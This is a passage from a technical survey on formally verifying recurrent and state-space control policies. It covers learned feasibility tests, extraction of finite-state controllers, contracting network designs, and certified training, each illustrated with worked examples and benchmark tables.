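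Yet the classifiers accepted between 11% and 13% of the random points in the navigation tasks. Strictly, every one of those acceptances is a mistake, so the reported accuracy of 98% to almost 100% must describe other examples. The classifier probably recognises hidden states close to those it saw in training. That can still be useful, since a policy usually acts in the same way on nearly identical hidden states. The best evidence for this comes from the 4 × 4 grid, where the exact method with an exact feasibility test found 1.44% violations, almost the same as with the learned test. However, the paper does not explain how the exact test assigns a volume to isolated points.

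The box-pushing results are another reason for caution. On the 10 × 10 grid, the classifiers accepted 20% of 100,000 samples but only 4% of a million. If the samples were drawn independently from one distribution, the two acceptance rates should be nearly the same.

Testing on held-out data cannot reveal histories missing from the data altogether. If the agent never took a certain detour during training, the classifier may reject the hidden states that detour produces, and the estimate will then omit any violations among them. Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that their certificates depend on how well training covers the feasible histories.

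### Shares, probabilities and proofs

Even if measured perfectly, the share of hidden-state volume that leads to failure can differ greatly from the probability that the agent fails in use. For the T-maze agent with a fading memory and disturbances of up to 0.02, the hidden states that cause a wrong turn after a right cue make up 15% of the feasible range at the junction, yet fewer than one random run in 40,000 goes wrong. A proof still fails because it has to cover those rare runs.

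The share of hidden states in which the agent misbehaves also depends on how the network stores its information. Suppose a hidden number ranges from 0 to 1 and the agent misbehaves above 0.9, so the share is 10%. A second agent that acts identically but stores the cube of that number misbehaves above 0.729, so its share is about 27%. Similarly, for feed-forward networks, the violation rate of Marzari, Corsi and colleagues is a probability of failure only if all inputs are equally likely.

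An engineer can estimate the probability of failure by running the agent in a simulator and counting the failed runs. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes a version called deep statistical model checking, in which the neural policy chooses the actions in an executable model of the task. Every hidden state in such a run is feasible because the agent reached it in the model, so this approach needs no classifier, but it needs probabilities for everything the environment may do. The tank model has none for the outflow, so an engineer would have to supply them, and the result would be only as reliable as those probabilities.

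Mayr, Visca and Yovine (2020), in *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, also test a network on whole input sequences, so any violation they find is real. If they find none, they obtain an upper limit on the probability of a violation under the distribution that supplied the sequences. Setting this limit takes fewer samples than estimating the probability. About 380 samples without a violation are enough to put the probability below 2% with a failure probability of 0.0005, whereas Hoeffding's inequality requires 10,368 for an estimate within two percentage points. However, their sequences are fixed in advance, so they do not respond to what the network does.

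Rare failures still take many random tests to find. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), which is about testing ordinary software, gives the example of a failure on one input in ten thousand. An engineer would need about 30,000 random runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The paper's remedy is to let a solver certify whatever regions of the input space it can and to sample only the rest.

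For runs of unlimited length, sampling may give no guarantee. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a coin tossed for ever. The probability of eventually getting heads is 1 if heads has any chance and 0 if it has none. No finite series of tails can distinguish the two cases. A statistical guarantee therefore needs outside knowledge, such as a list of the possible transitions or a lower limit on their probabilities. An inductive invariant needs no probabilities, because it covers every transition that the environment model allows, including those that no test run has taken.

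## Replacing continuous memory with a finite-state controller

The hidden states of a recurrent policy are hard to check because there are so many of them and nobody knows in advance which ones can occur. A finite-state controller has only a short list of memory states, called nodes, and a model checker can go through them all. An engineer can design such a controller directly or extract one from a trained network. If the controller is extracted, anything proved about it may not hold for the original network.

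### Two nodes and a Markov chain

A finite-state controller consists of a set of nodes, a starting node and two functions. The function α maps the current node n and the observation z to an action, and δ maps them to the next node. In some versions δ also depends on the action, or the functions are stochastic.

The environment in this line of work is usually a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It has finitely many states, actions and observations, and it assigns a probability to every possible next state.

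In the two-pump example, the agent has to alternate between pumps A and B while its gauge shows the same reading. A pump overheats if it runs twice in a row. The environment's state is either the pump that ran last or "overheated". One command in a hundred gets lost, in which case neither pump runs and the state stays the same. The controller has two nodes. In node 1 it commands pump A to run and moves to node 2, and in node 2 it commands pump B to run and moves to node 1.

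The product of the two pairs each environment state s with each node n. The probability of going from (s, n) to (s′, n′) is

P(s′ | s, α(n, z)) if n′ = δ(n, z), and 0 otherwise,

where z is the observation in state s. The pairs form a Markov chain, and a finite one.

| Last pump, node | Command | Next pair |
|---|---|---|
| B, 1 | A | (A, 2) with 0.99, (B, 2) with 0.01 |
| A, 2 | B | (B, 1) with 0.99, (A, 1) with 0.01 |
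| B, 2 | B | overheated with 0.99, (B, 1) with 0.01 |
| A, 1 | A | overheated with 0.99, (A, 2) with 0.01 |

If no command ever got lost, a system that started at (B, 1) would only ever visit the first two pairs, and the pumps would alternate for ever. A lost command puts the controller out of step, and its next command then repeats the last pump. Let e be the average number of steps until a pump overheats when the controller is in step, and f the average when it is out of step. The table gives

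e = 1 + 0.99e + 0.01f and f = 1 + 0.01e,

so e is about 102. A pump is certain to overheat eventually. If a light reported lost commands, the controller could stay in its node and repeat the command, and no pump would ever overheat.

These answers are exact and cover runs of unlimited length. According to *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, sound verification of a recurrent policy would in principle require listing every hidden state the policy can reach. The model checker can produce such a list for a finite-state controller, so it doesn't need a learned test of feasibility.

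More complicated requirements, such as "visit both depots again and again", need a third component. Ahmadi, Sharan and Burdick use a deterministic Rabin automaton, a finite machine that reads the run and tracks the LTL formula, in *Stochastic Finite State Control of POMDPs with LTL Specifications* (2020). The enlarged chain is still finite, and with probability 1 it ends up in a group of states that it never leaves. The model checker finds which groups satisfy the formula, then solves linear equations for the probability of reaching one of them. In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the formula's size. Ahmadi and colleagues also use this chain to design controllers without a neural network, adding nodes to raise the probability of success until the user stops the algorithm.

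### From a recurrent policy to a table

Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, start from a trained LSTM policy and turn its memory into nodes. They extended the method in *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2021). It works as a loop:

1. Compute a good policy for an agent that can see the full state, run it, and train the LSTM to imitate its actions from the observations alone.
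2. Insert a small network after the LSTM layer that compresses the hidden state into B numbers and rounds each to −1, 0 or 1. At most 3ᴮ different memory states remain.
3. Run the modified policy in the environment and record which memory state follows which, for each action and observation. The memory states that occur become the nodes.
4. Give the product of controller and POMDP to a probabilistic model checker, such as PRISM or Storm.
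5. If the requirement fails, collect the critical pairs of node and environment state, from which the chance of success is too low.

A failure can mean that the controller has too few nodes or that the network has not learned what to do. Carr and colleagues use the entropy of the action choice to tell which. They scale it so that 0 means the controller always picks the same action and 1 means it picks all actions equally often. If the average over the critical pairs is above a threshold such as 0.5, the network is probably guessing, and they give it more training data. Otherwise they enlarge the bottleneck. (One summary in the 2020 paper states this rule the wrong way round.)

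In the paper's small example, three cells look alike to the agent, which is equally likely to start in any of them. It must reach a target with probability at least 0.9. A one-node controller that always moves up succeeds only a third of the time. Because its choice has zero entropy, the method adds a second memory node. The resulting controller alternates between up and down and meets the requirement.

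When the network needs more data, the new training runs start from the critical states. The 2021 version also changes the actions it demonstrates there. For each observation z, it chooses action probabilities π(a) that maximise the smallest value of

Σₐ π(a) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) p(s′)

over all states s that look like z, where p(s′) is the chance of success from s′. The policy with full information takes the best action for each state separately, which is no use to an agent that cannot tell the states apart. The new demonstrations have to work reasonably well in all of them.

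Carr and colleagues compared the method with PRISM-POMDP, a tool that computes near-optimal policies. In the Navigation task, an agent with a limited view must cross a grid to a goal without hitting fixed or moving obstacles. In the Slippery task, it must go back and forth between two places and sometimes slides sideways. The table shows the probability of success and the time in seconds.

| Problem | Extracted controller | PRISM-POMDP |
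|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4 × 4 | 0.92 (160) | 0.93 (1,035) |
| Navigation, 5 × 5 | 0.95 (312) | out of memory |
| Navigation, 10 × 10 | 0.85 (2,561) | out of memory |
| Navigation, 30 × 30 | 0.97 (61,350) | out of memory |
| Slippery, 4 × 4 | 0.80 (180) | 0.90 (5) |
| Slippery, 5 × 5 | 0.89 (213) | 0.93 (83) |

The 30 × 30 problem has just over four million states by the paper's count, and the network used for it learned from runs on a 10 × 10 grid. Verification takes up very little of the total running time. On the 5 × 5 Navigation grid, it took 2.2 of the 312 seconds, while training took about 206.

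The controller is within 2% of the optimum on the 4 × 4 Navigation grid but ten percentage points short on the Slippery grid of the same size, so the 2% figure both papers give for the controllers is too generous. In a small version of RockSample, the rover task, the controller scored 15.0 and a planning tool scored 19.2. A policy that already sees everything never uses the rover's sensor, so the network had no examples of checking a rock to copy, and Carr and colleagues had to add random checks by hand. For Navigation on the 10 × 10 grid, the 2020 paper gives 0.90 and the later one gives 0.85, though both list the same running time to the hundredth of a second.

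### Learning an automaton by asking questions

The bottleneck limits the number of nodes before anyone knows how many the policy needs. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) instead starts with a very small automaton and adds states only when the network's behaviour requires them. The networks in the paper accept or reject given strings of letters, and no environment responds to their output.

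L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, can build a finite automaton from a recurrent network using two kinds of query. A membership query runs the network to see whether it accepts a particular string. The algorithm treats two beginnings of a string as the same state until it finds an ending that, when added to both, makes the network accept one and reject the other. An equivalence query checks whether the proposed automaton agrees with the network on every string and, if not, returns a string on which they differ.

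Equivalence queries are the difficult part. Weiss and colleagues answer them approximately, by comparing the automaton that L* proposes with a second one, built by dividing the network's hidden-state space into regions. When the two automata disagree about a string, the method checks the string against the network's output. If the proposal from L* is wrong, the string is a counterexample and L* adds a state; if the regions are wrong, the method splits one of them. Every counterexample is therefore real. But the two automata can agree and still both differ from the network, and Weiss and colleagues say that they cannot guarantee equivalence.

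The method recovered each of seven standard small languages in under two seconds. It was also tested in another 54 experiments on networks trained on random languages, and recovered the intended language exactly in 36 of them.

The method also found errors that testing had missed. An LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses was right on all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings, but within seconds the method found that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. No small automaton seems to describe this network, and a proposed automaton with 134 states matched it little better than chance.

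For networks trained on balanced brackets, each proposed automaton handled nesting only up to some depth, and each new counterexample extended that depth by one level. No finite automaton can handle the full language, because doing so requires a count with no upper limit.

### A proof about a different controller

The main objection to extraction is that the model checker verifies only the controller. The proof applies to the network only if the network and the controller output the same action after every history that can occur in the closed loop. Carr and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees "do not directly carry over" to the recurrent policy.

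A proof about an extracted controller may not hold for the network. For example, the T-maze agent with the fading memory h′ = 0.9h + e, where the disturbance e is −0.01, 0 or 0.01, is sure to turn correctly only in corridors of up to 22 steps. Extraction from runs in a 20-step corridor could give a controller with one node for "left" and one for "right", which matches the network on all of those runs. A model checker would prove this controller correct for corridors of any length, because its nodes never fade, but the network can still turn the wrong way in a corridor of 25 steps.

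A controller that usually acts as the network does can still be used to bound the network's chance of failure. Suppose that at each step of the controller's runs, the chance that the network would act differently is at most ε. The probability that their actions differ at least once in T steps is then at most Tε, so the network's chance of failing within T steps is at most Tε higher than the controller's. For ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, the increase is at most ten percentage points. For runs of unlimited length, the bound is useless unless ε is zero.

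To prove full agreement, a verifier could assign a region of hidden states to each node. It would have to show that from every state in a region, and for every observation that can occur, the network takes the node's action and moves into the next node's region. In the T-maze, the natural regions are h > 0 and h < 0, and the check correctly fails because h = 0.005 can become 0.0045 − 0.01 = −0.0055. Regions that pass this check form an inductive invariant of the network, so finding them requires the same search that extraction was meant to avoid.

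### Deploying the extracted controller

The usual solution is to deploy the controller instead of the network, using the network only to guide the controller's design. The proof then applies to the system in use, even if the controller imitates the network poorly. However, the controller performs somewhat worse than the network and may need many nodes.

Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the loss from replacing continuous memory with a finite-state controller. They trained a recurrent policy with PPO, which avoids the problem of copying a policy that observes the full state, and extracted a controller from it in one of two ways. Alergia, an existing algorithm, arranges recorded runs in a tree and merges branches whose continuations are statistically similar. Their own method trains a second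 network to imitate the first, but restricts its memory to a chosen number of discrete nodes.

The table compares this second method with the original networks and with Saynt, a leading tool that searches for controllers without a neural network. Higher values are better throughout. The values for the networks are estimates from 512 simulations, while those for the controllers are exact.

| Problem | States | Recurrent network | Extracted controller, 3 nodes | Saynt |
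|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.86 | 8.54 | 8.59 |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −48.17 | −48.70 | −36.91 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −12.56 | −12.71 | −16.12 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

Three nodes are enough to keep nearly all of the network's performance on these problems, and on the larger problems the extracted controllers clearly beat Saynt. The tasks evidently need little memory, so the results provide little evidence about tasks that need a lot. Both extraction methods use only the policy's observations and actions, so they should work on a state-space policy too, but Hudák and colleagues tested only recurrent ones.

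### Asking a planner instead of a network

If the network only makes suggestions, a planner can replace it. In *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026), L* queries DESPOT, a planner that samples possible futures and recommends an action for a given history, and builds a controller from the answers. Storm then computes the probability that this controller stays safe forever and compares it with a required threshold.

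Model checking replaces the query that Weiss and colleagues could only approximate. The controller only has to meet the specification, not agree with the planner on every history. A model checker can decide whether it meets the specification in time polynomial in the sizes of the POMDP and the controller. If the controller fails, Storm returns a set of unsafe runs. The algorithm searches these runs for a point where the planner would have acted differently, and L* uses that point to refine the controller.

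In their worked example, a robot has to avoid bad cells and stay inside a grid four cells wide with probability above 0.7. It sees only the colour of its cell, and each move fails with probability 0.1, leaving it where it was. The first controller has one node and always moves the robot right, so the robot leaves the grid within four steps with probability 0.9⁴, about 0.66. The planner would have moved the robot up after three moves to the right. The next controller has four nodes. It counts three moves to the right, then moves the robot up and down between two safe cells, and succeeds with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. As with the pumps, after a failed move the controller's count no longer matches the robot's position.

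Whether any policy exceeds a given safety threshold is undecidable, so the method cannot always succeed. But Chakraborty and colleagues prove that if some policy exceeds the threshold, a finite-state controller does too. With probability 1, a run that never becomes unsafe reaches a point where the agent's belief allows it to guarantee safety from then on. A policy that exceeds the threshold therefore reaches such a point within some finite number of steps d, with probability still above the threshold. A controller can remember the first d steps exactly and then switch to a safe strategy that needs only finite memory. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that the algorithm finishes if the planner itself behaves as a finite-state controller and is safe by a small margin.

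Both d and the controller may be large. In one test, a robot had to move right 50 times along a hallway whose cells look alike, and then down. The method found a controller with 53 nodes in 139 seconds. PAYNT, a tool that tries controllers of increasing size, found none in 600 seconds. In another test, a game where the agent draws cards at random and has to name the duplicate, the method found a controller with 356 nodes in 225 seconds for the four-card version but ran out of time on the five-card version.

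Other tools did better on other problems. On 20 random grids with a threshold of 0.5, the new method solved 8, while PAYNT solved 19 with a single node. Storm's own policy-building method found nothing useful on any of these grids, although it solved the hallway in one second with a randomised policy. Chakraborty and colleagues recommend running several methods side by side.

They also write that extracting controllers from recurrent policies, as Carr and colleagues do, provides no formal guarantees. This is true of the network, but a model checker does verify the extracted controller, so a deployed controller has the same kind of guarantee in both approaches.

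### Uncertain models

All these proofs depend on the probabilities in the POMDP. If pump commands got lost twice as often as the model assumes, the calculated 102 steps would be wrong. Hudák and colleagues therefore also look for one controller that works for a set of POMDPs, with up to 12,000 in their tests. After each extraction, they use PAYNT to find the POMDP on which the controller does worst, add that POMDP to the training set and train the network again. Choosing new POMDPs at random made training unstable on a drone problem and gave much worse controllers.

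A small memory reduces performance more here, because the controller must work out which environment it is in as well as what is happening there. On an obstacle-avoidance problem with 7,056 variants, the performance gap between network and controller widened as the network improved. Hudák and colleagues then trained the imitating network with ordinary continuous memory instead of nodes, and it performed as well as the original, so the loss came from the limit on memory and not from poor imitation.

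## Designing memory so that proofs succeed

A designer can also keep a continuous memory and build or train it so that errors in it stay small. Most methods for this make the memory forget, which is a problem if the agent needs the forgotten information.

### Contraction

A memory is contracting if two copies that start from different values converge when they receive the same inputs. *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (Revay, Wang and Manchester, 2021) requires the gap after t steps to be at most Kαᵗ times the initial gap, for some constant K and some α below 1.

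If two copies of the memory h′ = ah + u, with a between 0 and 1, start with different values and receive the same inputs, the inputs cancel when we subtract one copy from the other. Each step therefore multiplies the gap between them by a, so old errors fade. Inputs of size at most U have a combined effect of at most U/(1 − a). A smaller a makes errors fade faster and lowers this bound, but it also shortens the memory.

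The T-maze agent in its 20-step corridor shows the effect on a proof. The last column gives the largest disturbance under which the agent is still certain to turn the correct way.

| Decay factor a | Bound on accumulated error, for disturbances up to 0.01 | Cue left after 20 steps | Largest disturbance allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.0001% | 0.0000005 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 12% | 0.014 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 82% | 0.045 |
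| 0.999 | 10 | 98% | 0.049 |

The agent with the tightest error bound is the hardest to prove correct, because its memory of the cue fades faster than its errors do. Fast forgetting makes the proof easier only when the requirement does not depend on old information.

The bound U/(1 − a) assumes that inputs enter the memory at full weight. Under the zero-order hold, they enter with weight 1 − a, which cancels the denominator, so inputs of size at most ε can never move the memory by more than ε, however slow it is. Humphries and Midgley prove a similar result for a selective state-space model, where a changed input also changes the decay factor. They compare two runs whose step lengths Δ differ by a factor of at most e^ρ. If the levels that the inputs drive the state towards lie between −M and M and differ by at most η, two runs with the same start stay within

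η + 2M(e^ρ − 1)

of each other at every length. For M = 1, η = 0 and ρ = 0.1, that is 0.21. The bound does not get worse as the memory gets slower. It can still be very loose in practice: for whole blocks of a trained model, the bounds that Humphries and Midgley computed were more than 100,000 times larger than any change their attacks could produce.

### Networks that are contracting by construction

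With one hidden number, a designer can guarantee contraction by writing a = s(θ), where s is the logistic function. Training can then move θ anywhere, and a always stays between 0 and 1. Revay and colleagues do the same for a whole network. In their recurrent equilibrium network (REN), with x for the input, the update is

h′ = Ah + B₁w + B₂x + b
w = σ(Dw + C₁h + C₂x + c).

The vector w appears on both sides of the second equation, so the network has to solve for it at each step. If D has non-zero entries only below its diagonal, each entry of w depends only on earlier ones, and the network can compute them in order. A formula turns any list of numbers into weights for a contracting REN, so ordinary gradient descent can train it. Earlier methods had to satisfy matrix inequalities at every training step, which limited them to fairly small networks. The same construction can also limit how much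 a change in the inputs changes the outputs.

RENs include all stable linear systems and all deep feed-forward networks, so the guarantee still leaves a wide choice of networks. *Contracting Neural Networks* (2026) derives sharp conditions for contraction in two standard families of recurrent network, so that training can use more of the possible weights. *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* (2025) deals with shrinking a trained REN's hidden state, which would leave a verifier with fewer dimensions. *Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN* (2025) constructs RENs with a contracting inverse, which recovers the input sequence from the output sequence. A contracting network can therefore preserve all the information in its inputs, even though its hidden state gradually forgets them.

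### A stable network in an unstable loop

Proving that the network is contracting establishes little about how the agent behaves in its environment, because the definition compares two copies of the network that have different memories but receive the same inputs. In a closed loop, different memories soon lead to different inputs.

Suppose d is the distance of a water level from its target, and the agent corrects it using a running average:

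d′ = d − 2h,  h′ = 0.5h + 0.5d.

On its own, this memory halves any gap at every step. But the average lags behind the level, so the corrections arrive late and overshoot. Starting from d = 1 and h = 0, the level swings to −2.25 after four steps, 4.2 after seven and −9.0 after eleven, and the swings keep growing.

If the agent subtracts 0.5h instead of 2h, the loop is stable and the level settles at its target, but it first falls to 0.42 below it. It would therefore violate a requirement never to be more than 0.4 below the target, even though both the network and the loop are stable. A level that drifts forever within permitted limits, on the other hand, meets an "always" requirement without settling. Abate therefore gives each kind of property its own proof rule. Proving stability requires a Lyapunov function, which is smallest at the target and decreases along every run. Proving that the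 level stays within limits forever requires an inductive invariant.

One way to carry stability over from the network to the loop is to show the network only what it could not predict. Revay and colleagues use this approach, the Youla parameterisation, for linear systems. The tank with outflows w between 1 and 2 illustrates the idea. After adding a units at level x, the agent predicts that the next level will be x + a − 1.5. The error in this prediction is 1.5 − w, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5 whatever the agent does. Let the memory average these errors e and correct the inflow:

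h′ = 0.9h + 0.1e,  a = 6 − x − h.

If h starts at zero, it stays between −0.5 and 0.5. The next level is 6 − h − w, so if the level starts between 3.5 and 5.5, it stays in that range. The memory also compensates for differences in demand, so the level settles at 4.5 under any constant demand. The proof is short because the range of the memory's inputs no longer depends on the agent's behaviour.

The argument relies on an accurate model of the tank, because if the prediction ignored part of the effect of a, the errors would again depend on the actions. *React to Surprises* (2025) extends the approach to nonlinear, partially observed systems with a class of policies called Youla-REN. Every policy in this class is meant to keep the closed loop stable, whatever the reward or the training algorithm. *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (2025) applies RENs to flight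 and limits their sensitivity to allow for differences between the model and the real aircraft.

### Training a memory together with its proof

Another approach gives the hidden state a meaning from the start. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, use an observer, which keeps an estimate x̂ of the environment's state and corrects it after each observation. If f is the model of the environment, o the observation and ô the observation that x̂ would produce, the estimate changes by

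x̂′ = f(x̂, a) + φ(x̂, o − ô) − φ(x̂, 0),

where φ is a neural network. When the estimate is right, o equals ô, the last two terms cancel, and the estimate stays right. A second network chooses the action from x̂ and o.

The proof uses the coordinates (x, e) for the joint state, where e = x̂ − x is the estimation error. Training searches for a function V of x and e that is zero at the goal, positive elsewhere, and falls by at least a fixed fraction κ at every step. After n steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ⁿ times its starting value, so the system converges to the goal and the estimate converges to the true state.

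Earlier methods required V to fall everywhere in a chosen box, including states from which the system might leave the box. They then kept only the largest set of the form "V below some limit" that fitted inside the box. Yang and colleagues require only that, at every point in the box, either V falls and the next state stays in the box, or V is at least ρ. The states in the box with V below ρ then form an inductive invariant from which every run reaches the goal. In their small example, the system moves a tenth of the way to the goal at each step and V is the squared distance. The new condition certifies a whole square, while the old method certifies only the largest circle inside it, which covers 79% of the square's area.

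Quick searches for violations guide the networks' training. A verifier then checks the finished networks by bound propagation, splitting the box into smaller ones where the bounds are too loose. This method produced the first formally verified neural controllers with neural observers, for a pendulum and a two-dimensional quadrotor. The pendulum's observer receives only the angle, and the motor has at most a third of the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal.

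These proofs allow for an uncertain start but not for later disturbances, and they show only that the system converges to one goal. The observer also contains the model f, so the designer needs a good model before training begins.

In linear systems, an engineer can design the observer and the controller separately. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) gives a nonlinear counterpart. If the controller makes the system contracting and the observer is also contracting, together they form an exponentially stable loop. The paper uses this result to design controllers for systems modeled by a recurrent network.

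Other methods learn a contraction metric, a way of measuring distance in which neighbouring runs of the closed loop always get closer. *ContractionPPO* (2026) trains such a metric together with a walking policy for a four-legged robot. Penalising instability at sampled states does not prove stability at the states in between, so *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (2025) includes verification over a whole region in the training. *Learning stabilising policies for constrained nonlinear systems* (2025) comes closer to a temporal specification because it combines stability with an invariant set in which the system always respects its constraints, despite disturbances.

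### How training can hide slow memory

Xie and Alanwar trained state-space models with an objective that directly rewards provability. The models classify film reviews as positive or negative, and an opponent may replace any word with one of up to eight near-synonyms. A certificate proves that no combination of replacements changes a correct answer. This is an open-loop problem because the reviews do not respond to the model, but a long-running agent has the same kind of memory.

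The usual robust training computes intervals for the outputs and penalises the worst result they allow. It can do this only on inputs of limited length, here at most 512 words. Take one hidden number, or channel, with the update h′ = ah + (1 − a)x, and let x vary by ε either way. After n words from a known start, the uncertainty in h is

ε(1 − aⁿ).

For a = 0.9 and n = 512, this is almost ε. For a = 0.99999, it is only 0.5% of ε, but it approaches ε as the text gets longer. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by slowing channels down, without making the model safer on long texts. Xie and Alanwar prove that this is possible in Mamba and minGRU. Some state-space layers do not multiply their input by 1 − a, so slowing their channels does not reduce the penalty in this way.

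The problem also appeared in minGRU models with standard robust training, whose slowest channels had time constants between 44,000 and 620,000 words. Certification succeeded for 76% of the reviews alone, but for only 11% when any number of copies of a 1,024-word licence text could come before the review, with synonyms allowed in the licence text too.

Xie and Alanwar tried two kinds of remedy. The first adds a penalty computed for unlimited text. This penalty covers either an infinitely long context only or every number of copies at once. The second caps the time constants at τ, which multiplies every decay factor by 1 − 1/τ. The table shows averages over three runs, and its certificates hold for any number of copies.

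| Training | minGRU accuracy | minGRU certified | Mamba accuracy | Mamba certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard robust training | 84.0% | 11.1% | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| Cap of 128 words | 84.5% | 67.3% | 81.2% | 72.1% |
| Cap of 512 words | 83.7% | 62.5% | 82.8% | 63.3% |
| Penalty for infinite context | 82.9% | 69.6% | 79.9% | 70.6% |
| Penalty for every number of copies | 82.3% | 71.9% | 73.3% | 66.2% |
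| Same penalty, cap of 512 words | 83.7% | 72.2% | 72.2% | 65.0% |

For minGRU, every remedy raised the certified share at least fivefold and lowered accuracy by less than two points. Mamba's results varied more. With the penalty for every number of copies, two of its three runs stayed below 78% accuracy, with or without the cap. In one of them, the slowest channel had a time constant of only about 40 words.

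### What the certified models remembered

These certificates concern text that comes before the review, and the easiest way for a model to be safe from that text is to forget it. With a cap of 512 words, each channel keeps at most 14% of its state over 1,024 words, so certifying the model for every number of copies is not much harder than certifying it for one.

Xie and Alanwar therefore placed neutral text after the review and tested whether the answer still depended on the review. After 4,096 words, the models with the cap of 512 and the extra penalty showed no detectable memory of the review. They gave the same answer for two different reviews followed by the same text at least 98% of the time, and their accuracy was at chance.

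The cap may not be the cause, since most of the uncapped models had also forgotten the review by then, including those without robust training. The task did not reward retaining the review. The exception was minGRU with standard robust training, which still retained a trace of it in two of three runs and also had the fewest certificates.

A second task did require memory, because the models had to answer after a gap of up to 1,024 neutral words. In this table, the certificates cover synonyms in the review, in the 1,024 words after it and in any number of copies before it. Where Mamba's runs differed greatly, the table gives the range.

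| Training | minGRU accuracy after 1,024 words | minGRU certified | Mamba accuracy after 1,024 words | Mamba certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robust training | 86.8% | – | 86.4% | – |
| Standard robust training | 83.0% | 8.8% | 80.5% | 2.1% |
| Cap of 128 words | 52.3% | 43.7% | 71.1% | 69.6% |
| Cap of 2,048 words | 81.0% | 66.0% | 78.2% | 68.9% |
| Penalty for infinite context | 81.4% | 9.3% | 68.8% | 65.6% |
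| Penalty for every number of copies | 78.6% | 72.4% | 52–78% | 51–73% |
| Same penalty, cap of 512 words | 72.8% | 67.3% | 50–80% | 50–74% |

The minGRU models with a cap of 128 show why a certified share should be reported with accuracy. They have certificates for 44% of the reviews but are right only about half the time. They give nearly the same answer to every review, which keeps their accuracy low and makes their answers easy to certify.

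Only the cap of 2,048 words, twice the longest gap in training, met the criteria that Xie and Alanwar had set in advance. In all three runs of both models, it kept most of the certificates and stayed within five points of standard robust training on memory. The result depends somewhat on where they set the thresholds, because for minGRU, the penalty for every number of copies gave more certificates and only narrowly missed the memory criterion.

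The cap of 2,048 words lowered accuracy by only about two points at the longest gap, less than robust training itself did. The loss grows beyond that length, and after 4,096 words the models with this cap were right 62% to 66% of the time, compared with 78% to 79% for models given standard robust training.

### Must a provable memory fade?

A designer can have both memory and a proof for a fixed period, but must know the period in advance to choose a memory that fades slowly enough. The T-maze agent with a = 0.99 and the models with the cap of 2,048 words both use such a memory.

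A contracting memory cannot retain a usable cue indefinitely. If two runs receive different cues and then the same inputs, their memory states converge until no fixed output layer can reliably tell them apart. Xie and Alanwar prove a related limit for their certificates. No single box can cover following text of every length and still certify both positive and negative reviews, but one can cover text of limited length. For the models with the cap of 2,048, one such certificate covered about half of the reviews for up to 1,024 words after the review, in steps of 256.

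A memory that does not contract everywhere can hold a cue for ever and still be easy to verify. Let the T-maze agent use

h′ = clip(2h + e),

where clip replaces values above 1 by 1 and values below −1 by −1. Two ReLUs are enough to build it, since clip(z) = ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1) − 1. Suppose the disturbances e are at most 0.5 in size. From h = 1, the value before clipping is at least 1.5, so h returns to exactly 1. The same holds for −1. The condition gh = 1, with g for the cue, is therefore an inductive invariant, and the agent turns correctly after a corridor of any length. It tolerates disturbances 36 times as large as the agent with a = 0.9 could in a corridor of only 20 steps.

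This memory pushes small values apart, so 0.01 and −0.01 end up at opposite extremes. No REN can represent it, because every REN is contracting. If the agent misreads the cue at the start, this memory keeps the wrong value for ever, while a contracting memory recovers from any wrong value once it receives correct inputs. The tank policy loses little by forgetting, because it gets new evidence about demand at every reading, whereas the T-maze agent sees its cue only once.
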